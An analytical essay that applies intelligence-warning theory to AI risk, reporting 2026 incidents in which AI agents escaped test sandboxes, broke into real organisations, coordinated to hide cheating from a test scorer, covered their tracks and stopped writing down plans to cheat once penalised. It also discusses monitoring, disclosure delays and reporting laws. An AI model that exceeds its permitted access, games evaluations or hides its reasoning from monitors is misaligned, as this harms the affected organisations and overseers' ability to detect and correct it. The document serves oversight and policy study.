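In 1978 the Director of Central Intelligence gained a senior adviser, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who was to see that warnings reached him in time and in a form useful to policymakers. The post lasted until 2011, but its holder had no power to make anyone respond. On 25 July 1990 Charles Allen, who then held the post, put the chance of an Iraqi operation against Kuwait at better than 60 per cent, and he warned again the day before the invasion of 2 August. Arab leaders were telling the Bush administration that Saddam Hussein was bluffing, and the administration did not reinforce the Gulf. The Small Wars Journal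 column counts Kuwait as a strategic surprise because events moved too fast for leaders to deter Iraq or prepare. The administration certainly could not have moved an army to the Gulf in the eight days after Allen's 25 July warning, but it had time to threaten Iraq explicitly.

### Betts's case against reform

Betts would expect little from another post or procedure. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* he argued that organisational reforms cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures, partly because the reforms atrophy. He cited the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who thought that in the long run institutions put authority, departmental peace and established doctrine ahead of knowledge. Betts considered the usual proposals: worst-case analysis, devil's advocates, merged agencies, rewards and penalties for analysts, and training leaders to think differently. He concluded that each either takes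 more time than leaders have or creates new problems while solving old ones. Even in a brief junior post on the National Security Council staff, he had never had time to read all the relevant analyses.

After the 1973 war, Israelis discussed six reforms, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central unit to evaluate intelligence. In a footnote, Betts matched each reform to something the United States had already created, yet the United States had also failed to foresee the war.

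Later history partly bears him out. After 1973 the American agencies tried to set up a devil's advocacy programme, which CIA's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes as largely unknown fifty years on. The Carter administration moved the national intelligence officers into a new assessment centre and the Reagan administration moved them out again. Zegart (2011), in *Implementing Change*, argues that such organisations are hard to repair because the more specialised they become, the harder it is for one part to understand or improve the work of another, and that classification makes this worse.

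Grabo replies that few people in the intelligence trade accept that failure is inevitable. She argues that in nearly every case where a response would have mattered, people ignored, misjudged or unconvincingly presented significant indications, and that people can learn from such mistakes. She wants better training for analysts and policymakers, and closer contact between them. Her reply answers the charge of inevitability better than the charge of atrophy, because training fades too.

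A better reply is that none of the proposals Betts rejected commits the recipient of a warning to a response. They change what a leader hears or how he thinks about it, so they all need his attention during a crisis. A trigger agreed in advance, which sets off a specified response once a stated condition is met, needs his attention beforehand, when he has more to spare.

Reforms also decay at different rates. The Watch Committee lasted 25 years and the post of warning officer 33, while CRITIC has outlived both. Anyone can check whether a CRITIC message arrived within ten minutes, whereas a warning officer's influence depended on who held the post and who would take his calls. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest writing a duty to respond as a procedure with a time limit.

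Betts himself trusts binding rules in one setting. According to a review published by the Federation of American Scientists (2007), he accepts wider domestic surveillance in his book *Enemies of Intelligence* if the government may use the data only against terrorism and breaches carry severe penalties. However, such a prohibition is easier to enforce than a duty to act, because a forbidden act is usually easier to identify than a failure to act.

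### Triggers in humanitarian aid

Aid agencies have often seen forecasts go without a timely response, and some have tried to prevent this with triggers. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government funds, began to warn of a food crisis in eastern Africa in the second half of 2010. In March 2011 it warned that famine was possible in Somalia if the spring rains failed. The rains failed, and the United Nations declared a famine in parts of southern Somalia on 20 July. Large sums arrived only after that. In a 2013 study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the warning network, Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that the crisis caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five.

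The famine declaration had become an unofficial trigger, and it was a bad one because nobody can declare a famine until people are already dying in large numbers. On the international scale, a famine requires at least two deaths a day for every 10,000 people, along with extreme hunger and widespread acute malnutrition.

A better trigger alone would not have been enough. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and had banned several aid agencies, and American counter-terrorism law exposed agencies to prosecution if their supplies reached the group. Money released in March would have met the same obstacles. In 2017 drought again threatened the country with famine. Donors paid early, agencies could reach more people, and Somalia escaped famine, though no rule compelled anyone to act. The memory of 2011 was probably part of the reason, and Betts would expect that memory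 to fade.

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund has since agreed in advance to release money when forecasts meet set conditions. For floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, agencies would prepare if a forecast showed severe flooding about ten days ahead, and would start distributing aid if a firmer forecast showed it about five days ahead. Forecasts met both conditions in July 2020, and the fund released about $5.2 million. The World Food Programme used part of it to send about $53 to each of some 23,000 households.

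Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, compared families who received the money with similar families who did not. Recipients were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed on less costly terms. The payments were not assigned at random, and because the comparison families received no transfer, the 36 per cent difference mainly reflects the effect of getting cash, whenever it comes. The more direct evidence on speed is that families who got the money even one day earlier ate slightly better than those who got it later.

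The scheme also meets Wohlstetter's conditions. If the flood had not come, some poor families would have been $53 better off, and the fund could have paid again the next year without embarrassment.

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had a binding trigger too, but it paid late. The Bank created it after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when help had been slow. In 2017 investors bought $320 million of bonds that paid high interest. If an outbreak met written criteria, some or all of the investors' money would go to poor countries. Investors wanted criteria that nobody could dispute, so the Bank based them on the number of deaths, the number of countries affected and the number of weeks elapsed.

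The World Bank's pandemic bonds could pay out for Ebola only if at least 20 people had died in a second country. The epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, nearly all of them in Congo, and the bonds paid nothing. A separate fund within the same facility, which officials could spend at their discretion, gave about $60 million. For a coronavirus, the bonds could not pay out until at least twelve weeks after the outbreak began. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, the outbreak met the bonds' criteria on 31 March, and the Bank then divided about $196 million among 64 countries. The Bank dropped its plans for a successor.

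In each of these cases the timing depended on what people had chosen to measure. A forecast can trigger a response earlier than a death count can, but it is easier to dispute and sometimes wrong. It is therefore a good trigger only for a response that does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary.

### What a binding rule costs

A rule that sets the response threshold in advance removes delay, but conditions may change afterwards. Israel's mobilisation plans assumed at least two days' warning, which it did not get in 1973. An expiry date would help, since officials would have to justify renewing the rule every few years.

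Staging the response makes an imperfect trigger more tolerable. In the border example, troops mass before 80 of the 100 attacks and on 990 other occasions. A full response costs 1 and averts a loss of 10, so a leader who responded fully every time would lose 270 overall. Suppose instead that each massing triggers only preparations, such as cancelling leave and moving fuel, at a cost of 0.1. The full response follows only if a second indicator appears, which happens in 60 of the 80 real cases and 99 of the false ones. The preparations then cost 107 and the full responses 159. The full responses avert 600 in damage, so the country gains 334. However, it makes no full response to 20 attacks that it had some sign of, and the scheme depends on the second indicator appearing soon enough. The two conditions for the Jamuna floods work in the same way.

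Binding rules can also be gamed. If Israel had bound itself to call up its reserves whenever Egypt massed troops on the canal, Egypt could have worn it down with repeated exercises. An attacker who knows the threshold can also stay just below it. People on the defender's side have reasons to bend the rule too. Analysts who know that a certain phrase will release money or troops will choose their words with that in mind, and a government that fears for its trade may be slow to report the deaths that would trigger a payment.

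One way to limit the damage is to let the response go ahead unless a named person cancels it and records why. A minister who would otherwise wait too long, fearing blame for a false alarm, would then risk blame only if he cancelled. This may overcorrect, because he would have little reason ever to cancel, even with good evidence that the alarm was false.

The humanitarian cases offer no guidance on provocation, because a river does not react to flood preparations. Grabo warns that a large mobilisation may deter an enemy who has not yet decided to attack, but may also provoke a pre-emptive strike that would not otherwise have happened. In July 1914 German war plans depended on defeating France before Russia was ready to fight. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany responded with an ultimatum and declared war on 1 August. Historians disagree about how far the plans, rather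 than the men who chose to follow them, caused the war, but the plans left less time to prevent it.

Governments can therefore bind themselves more safely to measures that do not threaten anyone. The simple precautions that Short neglected in Hawaii, such as dispersing his aircraft, could hardly have alarmed Japan. There is a stronger case for leaving mobilisation to judgement, and requiring governments to explain within a fixed time why they have not mobilised does less harm than requiring them to mobilise.

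Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, applies several of these ideas to a hypothetical American government project to build AI that matches humans at every cognitive task. She proposes an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, through which technical staff would report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders. To produce a response, she relies on separate rules that would fix the level of risk at which development must stop, and on a board of technical experts with legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or refuse the training of new models. The thresholds for reporting a capability would be well below those for a halt, so that the board would hear of a danger while it still had time to consider it. She acknowledges that the science of testing AI models is young and that many existing thresholds are vague. Even a board with full authority,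 ample means and a clear duty would depend on others to tell it when a model had crossed a threshold.

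## Whether AI dangers are detected in time

Even a board with the power to halt an AI project has to learn that something is wrong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including how a national AI project could recognise that its strategy is too dangerous. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects catastrophe if AI development stays on its present course, so they are inclined to see the problem as hard. But an optimist would need an answer too. The decision-failure thesis assumes that signs of the danger were available to the victim, and there has been no AI catastrophe whose archives could show whether that holds for AI.

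### How an AI danger differs from an attack

Someone who plans an attack has to choose a day and a place, and warning officers look for the preparations. People who use AI to plan an attack fit this pattern well enough, but most of the harms that researchers fear from AI systems themselves do not. A model may learn during training to cheat at its tasks or get round restrictions, though its developers did not intend it to. Because no one has scheduled the resulting harm, no one can give tactical warning of it. The nearest equivalent is a specific finding, such as that a particular model has broken out of a particular test.

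Evidence can mislead even when there is no enemy. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that they found roughly 700 agents had acted together and had often tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI thinks the models were trying to hide their cheating on a test from its scoring system. The effect on an investigator is much like that of the dummy radio traffic of 1941, although nobody had planned to deceive anyone outside the test.

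An AI danger may also build up gradually, without the clear start that an attack has. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and concludes that it may be difficult or impossible to know when they have reached the point of no return. Much depends on how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model. Better methods keep reducing that amount, by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year according to the estimates Barnett cites. If governments could control training until the requirement had fallen a thousandfold, they would have more than six years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster. An analyst could read every relevant paper and still not know which rate is right. Barnett adds that the danger from models that automate AI research may be less apparent than that from models that could do harm directly.

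Interpreting an indicator also requires a record of past cases. Grabo could cite 162 planned attacks when she discussed how often attackers keep to schedule, but no AI catastrophe has happened. In the border example, the leader knew how often troops massed before attacks and how often they massed in quiet weeks. AI developers are starting to learn how often a worrying sign appears when no catastrophe follows. They can only guess how often it would appear before a catastrophe, and without that figure they can't use Bayes' rule to calculate a probability.

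In 1973, Egyptian and Syrian tanks stood in the open, where Israel could count them. With AI, only the developer has the full record of what a model does in training and testing, and it earns money by continuing development. A minister can discount a warning after others have collected the evidence, but a company can also decide how hard to look for evidence.

In one respect, though, AI developers are better placed than any intelligence service. They have transcripts of what their models did, often including the models' written reasoning, and can search them months later. They can also rerun a model under different conditions, which analysts in 1941 could not do with the Japanese navy.

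### What tests and monitoring can measure

Some tests measure what a model can do. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, and the method works only if the model fails a fair share of the longer ones. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can therefore establish that a newer model has passed 16 hours, but not whether it has reached 20 hours or 200. A plan to trigger some response when models could do a month's work would be useless until someone built a test with longer tasks.

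The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on long simulated cyber operations. It found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complex, multi-step operations. OpenAI (2026) pointed this out when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and one other model. The Institute's finding was a strategic warning about what such models could do, but nobody could have inferred from it that agents would attack a real company to do well in a test.

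What a model tends to do can differ from what it is able to do, and it depends heavily on the set-up. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but a rate measured in one set-up may be wrong by a factor of a hundred in another.

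Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which they had entered real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who does 1,000 runs would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. These figures are only an illustration, because the true rate depends on how many of the runs had an open route to the internet. They suggest that a small test that finds no dangerous behaviour is weak evidence that a model is safe.

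Models may also behave well because they suspect they are being tested, which gives their testers false reassurance. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Models have also done damage by mistaking the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three models that were wrongly told they had no internet access and at first took the real systems they reached for part of the exercise. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. The newest of the three stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In both kinds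 of case, testers see how a model behaves given what it believes about its surroundings, and it may believe something different outside the test.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may help with this, because the reasoning may reveal what the model intends. OpenAI found that the models in its July incident were highly explicit in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the scoring system. But OpenAI has also reported that this kind of monitoring has become less reliable. In 2025, its researchers penalised a model in training for writing down plans to cheat, and the model kept cheating but learned to leave the plans out. If developers also use the written reasoning to correct a model, they may lose it as a source of warning.

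Some detection tools worked but were not running. OpenAI later applied the automatic review system from its public products to records of the July incident, and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had left such safeguards off during the test to measure the models' full abilities. Israel also had a reason for seldom using its listening devices in 1973. But a monitor that only observes a model, unlike a safeguard that limits it, need not distort a test much.

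### Five incidents in 2026

In all the incidents below, AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation while their developers were testing them or using them internally. The dates come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) and, for Australia, government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

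| Incident | Event | Developer discovered it | Those affected were told | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September and widened its search |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one could not yet be reached | Anthropic had stopped cyber tests on 23 July; it published an account on 30 July |
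| Google, three companies | May | Late July | By 18 September | Google confirmed the breaches publicly on 18 September; its testing firm changed its procedures |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | The agency read the email on 11 September and took the portal offline on the 15th |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July; Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion | OpenAI halted the tests by 20 July and shut down the main model involved on the 25th |

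Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal publishes statistics about it. OpenAI staff had been using an internal model to research medical spending. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

The same dates show how long each developer took to find out and how long it then took to tell those affected.

| Incident | Not knowing | Knowing but not yet telling |
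|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | About seven months | Less than six weeks |
| Anthropic, from April | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest case | Three days for the organisations it could reach |
| Google, May | About two to three months | Not published; at most about eight weeks |
| Medicare portal, June | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Hugging Face, July | Nine days from the first intrusion | Less than a day |

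In each case the developer was probably unaware of the danger for longer than it knew about it without disclosing it, though for Google the difference may be small. Even a better chief executive could not have responded to a danger the company had not yet discovered. These delays in detection are therefore evidence against simply applying the decision-failure thesis to AI, at least for incidents of this size.

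Developers could seldom rely on the victims to detect intrusions. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. Hugging Face, the exception, detected and stopped the intrusion, and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

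### Why the developers did not know

Little of the delay in detecting the incidents was due to missing evidence, because Anthropic already had the transcripts. It began its review on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts the same day and identified all three incidents the next day, although the transcript of the earliest had been in its files since April. As with Korea before June 1950, nobody had looked hard. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner.

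No warning had reached anyone able to respond, so this was a failure of detection. But money can fix this kind of failure fairly easily, unlike the shortage of codebreakers and code clues before Pearl Harbor. The people who ran the tests also decided how much to spend on reading transcripts, so a critic could fairly call it a failure of decision as well.

A single review can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's July review missed the January case. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports that the company had relied on an AI-run search to choose which records to examine, and found the gaps only when it was assembling records to share with METR. The company blamed its haste to disclose, and said it had trusted Claude merely because Claude said it believed something. It then extended the search to about 481 million records, confirming the four known incidents and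 finding no others of similar or greater severity.

In a search of that size, a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless record in a thousand would produce about 481,000 false alerts alongside four real incidents. No team could read them all carefully, so the developer must either use a much more accurate monitor or let another AI sort the alerts. Anthropic's experience in July shows the risk of letting an AI sort them.

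When one company doesn't disclose an incident, that can also keep other companies from discovering their own. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, the firm whose test environment its models had been using. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, which is when Google learned of its own breaches from May. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led to the discovery of most of the other incidents within about ten days.

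So the columns of the second table are not quite independent. If a developer had published something similar in June, Anthropic and Google would probably have found their cases several weeks sooner. Openness between companies is a form of detection, and it costs much less than a new monitoring system.

### Knowing and not telling

The clearest delay of the other kind followed the Medicare portal breach. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It had known for at least 29 of those days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

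Its explanation resembles that of a leader who waits for one more report. A full investigation makes a warning more precise, and precise warnings are easier to believe. But the first step the agency needed to take was to shut a statistics portal, which risked very little. The agency shut it within five days of learning of the problem, including a weekend. By the reasoning of the response threshold, a rough notice in mid-August would have justified the shutdown.

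Google gave a different reason for its silence. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google thought the breaches did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. It compared them to a "bug bounty", in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. That comparison is weak, since a company that offers a bounty has agreed to the search. Google contacted the three companies but did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal asked.

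If the purpose of reporting is to warn, whether an incident caused harm is also a poor test of whether it is worth reporting. A field hospital near a border harms nobody, but it can be a sign of a coming attack. A harmless breach may likewise be an early sign of a harmful one, and other developers can use that warning only if they hear about the breach.

People disagree about what the breaches show. Irregular says that the cases at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that occurred in its tests were all part of one issue, a set-up that mistakenly left internet access open. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the cases are therefore about managing a supplier, whereas four separate escapes would have been about what the models can do. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, replied to Google that models were going beyond their bounds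 and carrying out real attacks.

The open connection explains how the models got out, but not why Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had reached real systems, as it did in all four of the runs that breached one organisation. The supplier explanation doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, because the agents defeated the controls meant to keep them in. An analyst who counted every breach as a separate sign of danger would still be overcounting several of them, the same error as treating planted reports about German intentions as independent.

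Any estimate of typical delays from these five cases should also allow for missing cases. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* mentions a May breach of RubyGems, a software distribution service, which OpenAI revealed only months later. Incidents that nobody has yet discovered have the longest delays and appear in no table, so the true average delay must be longer than the known cases suggest.

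### The signs inside OpenAI before July

Of the five rows, the Hugging Face one looks best because the attack went undetected for only nine days and was then reported without delay. It looks worse if we count from when OpenAI's staff first saw the behaviour that led to the attack.

Around 26 May, 46 days before the first intrusion, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and communicating with one another in an unintended way. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cyber test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July a further alert led them to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, tightened some controls and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began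 on 11 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as OpenAI missing several warning signs and failing to act on them, which are two different faults. In May, the problem was mostly that the warning did not reach the right people. OpenAI says that as late as 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the agents' message board or grasp what it meant, although a team had seen it in use six weeks earlier. The FBI's warning to the Democratic National Committee stalled in a similar way at the committee's help desk.

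The advice of 27 June is closer to a failure of decision. The responders had a specific, recent alert, and they knew that agents built to find security flaws were behaving in unplanned ways inside the company's network. Stopping one test run would have wasted some computing time and delayed a result, and even a small chance of serious trouble would have justified that. A more cautious responder with the same alert might well have stopped it. But the responders would probably also have stopped it if someone had told them what the other team had seen in May.

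The July response shows a weakness at a later stage. OpenAI acted quickly, but it repaired the faults it had found and restarted the tests before it understood why the agents were looking for them. The new fixes lasted a day. In hindsight, OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The signals stood out less at the time, among the ordinary failures and alerts of a large research network, but on 27 June the responders had already noticed the signal and judged that it did not matter enough.

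A halt in June might only have postponed the trouble. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the models, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. A lasting fix required changing the training, and the evidence for that was in records nobody had yet reviewed for that purpose. Halting tests also leaves a company less able to find out how dangerous its models are, as happened for a time when Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July and OpenAI disabled the test behind the attack.

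Outsiders could say little about the choices OpenAI made in May and June. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, after most of the early signs had appeared. METR also had only partial access to the company's data. Anthropic has since offered METR broader terms for an eight-week investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the incident periods and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension.

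## Who receives AI warnings and what they must do

METR may read Anthropic's transcripts, but it cannot order Anthropic to act on what it finds. The second and third premises of the decision-failure thesis are that a warning reached leaders in time and that they were wrong not to act on it. For AI, both premises depend on who receives the warnings and what the recipients must then do.

Few of those who receive warnings about AI are obligated recipients, meaning they have the authority, the means and a duty to respond. By December 2026, legislators had imposed several duties on the companies that develop AI models to report dangers, but very few on those who read the reports to respond.

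| Recipient | Authority | Means | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Full control of their own models | Yes | Mostly what their own safety framework promises |
| EU AI Office | Can question, evaluate, restrict and fine | Partly, since the companies hold the evidence | No deadline for using its powers |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Collects reports | Limited | To guard and summarise the reports |
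| New York's DIGIT office | Collects reports and oversees compliance | Growing | To run the reporting system |
| Illinois's independent auditors | Check compliance | From 2027 | To carry out an audit |
| US and UK testing institutes | None over developers | Skilled testers | None |
| Auditors and board committees under the White House accord | What each company gives them | From the start of 2027 | Voluntary |

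### Company leaders and their own promises

A developer's managers usually hear of a danger before anyone else, and they can stop a test or a training run within hours. What they must do depends mostly on the safety framework their company has written for itself. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the promises in these frameworks as "if-then commitments", in which a dangerous capability must be followed by a safeguard or a halt. A company that has settled both parts in advance does not have to predict when the danger will come. Such a commitment is a pre-agreed trigger, but the company that sets it can also change it.

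Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, included commitments to pause or halt. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced these commitments with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A Risk Report can warn its readers without requiring anyone to stop. Mehta thinks the change makes it more urgent for developers to have formal plans for shutting down a dangerous model. The best defence of the change is that a company could hardly have kept the old promise alone. Mengesha and colleagues observe that commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint when nobody verifies or enforces it.

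OpenAI halted its cyber tests in July 2026 without an order from any regulator, so its leaders had the authority and the means to stop. But they also decided when to restart, and the first time they did so within two days, before they understood why the agents were misbehaving. A framework that only sets conditions for stopping leaves out the harder decision of what a company must know before it resumes.

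Frameworks also differ in how often they require companies to test for danger. In September 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework called for tests each time a model's effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. If it grew 64-fold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. Mengesha and colleagues write that the danger thresholds also differ substantially between companies, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

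A company may fail to keep even a promise to inform the public. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project complained in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. California law forbids large developers to lie about whether they are following their own frameworks. This gives such promises some force, but it also gives companies a reason to put less in their frameworks.

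### The European AI Office

Among the public bodies that receive warnings, the European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of the most capable models must have outside experts test their models, and must themselves monitor the models after release and report serious incidents.

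In October the Office asked developers about their security, outside testing and monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, and other reporters called this an investigation, but by the middle of the month the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still did not know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

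Her account covers two separate failures. If a company knew of an incident and the Commission read about it in a newspaper, delivery failed. If the company did not know, it had nothing to report, so no reporting law would have helped.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers the 2026 incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts reject this reading. A court may have to decide whether a test becomes a real-world test when the model breaks into a real company.

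Even if the official is right, the Office gains jurisdiction late. The OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026 had the most useful warning of the year, but on the official's reading the AI Act would not yet have applied. The Office also has no deadline for using its powers or explaining why it has not. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups were still urging European leaders in November to back full enforcement, which they would not need to do if the Act obliged the Commission to respond.

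### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of three similar state laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 at about the same time. Their deadlines and penalties differ.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | AI Office | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
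| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

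In New York, a company that gives the 24-hour notice must still file the 72-hour report. The 72 hours run from the moment the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois has similar requirements and adds independent audits of developers' compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Auditors are useful because they don't have to wait for a company to report bad news, but a compliance audit may miss a danger that the company's own rules don't mention.

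A New York penalty would hardly affect a big company's decisions. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would risk at most $3 million there for a repeated violation, about 0.015 per cent of its revenue. In the EU it would risk $600 million.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. In New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does the theft of a model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned. The law's "catastrophic risk" concerns more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. California's threshold is much the same. The law firm ZwillGen describes California's reportable incidents more broadly, as including behaviour that materially risks death or serious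 injury. Even so, California's law, SB 53, did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state legislator behind SB 53, calls that gap a mistake. The governor had vetoed a broader bill before he signed SB 53.

The narrow definition is poorly suited to the purpose of reporting. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need to hear of critical incidents "to intervene before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". A rule that requires a report only after an injury has the same fault as the World Bank's pandemic bonds, which could pay out only after enough people had died.

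If these laws had covered the breach of the Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI would have had to report it sooner. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September. New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August at the latest and California's on 27 August. But the report would have gone to a state office, and only the Australian agency could take the portal offline. Neither law would have shortened the seven months before Anthropic discovered its January case, because both deadlines are counted from when a company learns of an incident.

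The states require much less of their own offices than of developers. California's Office of Emergency Services must set up a reporting channel, produce a yearly summary and, according to the statutory text on CounselStack, take "all necessary precautions" to limit who can read the reports on internal use of models. The office, which normally deals with fires and earthquakes, has no matching duty to contain the danger that a report describes. New York is building more expertise. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

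Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Secrecy makes companies more willing to be candid, but in July 2026 OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A confidential report can have the same effect only if the recipient passes the lesson on. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange these reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

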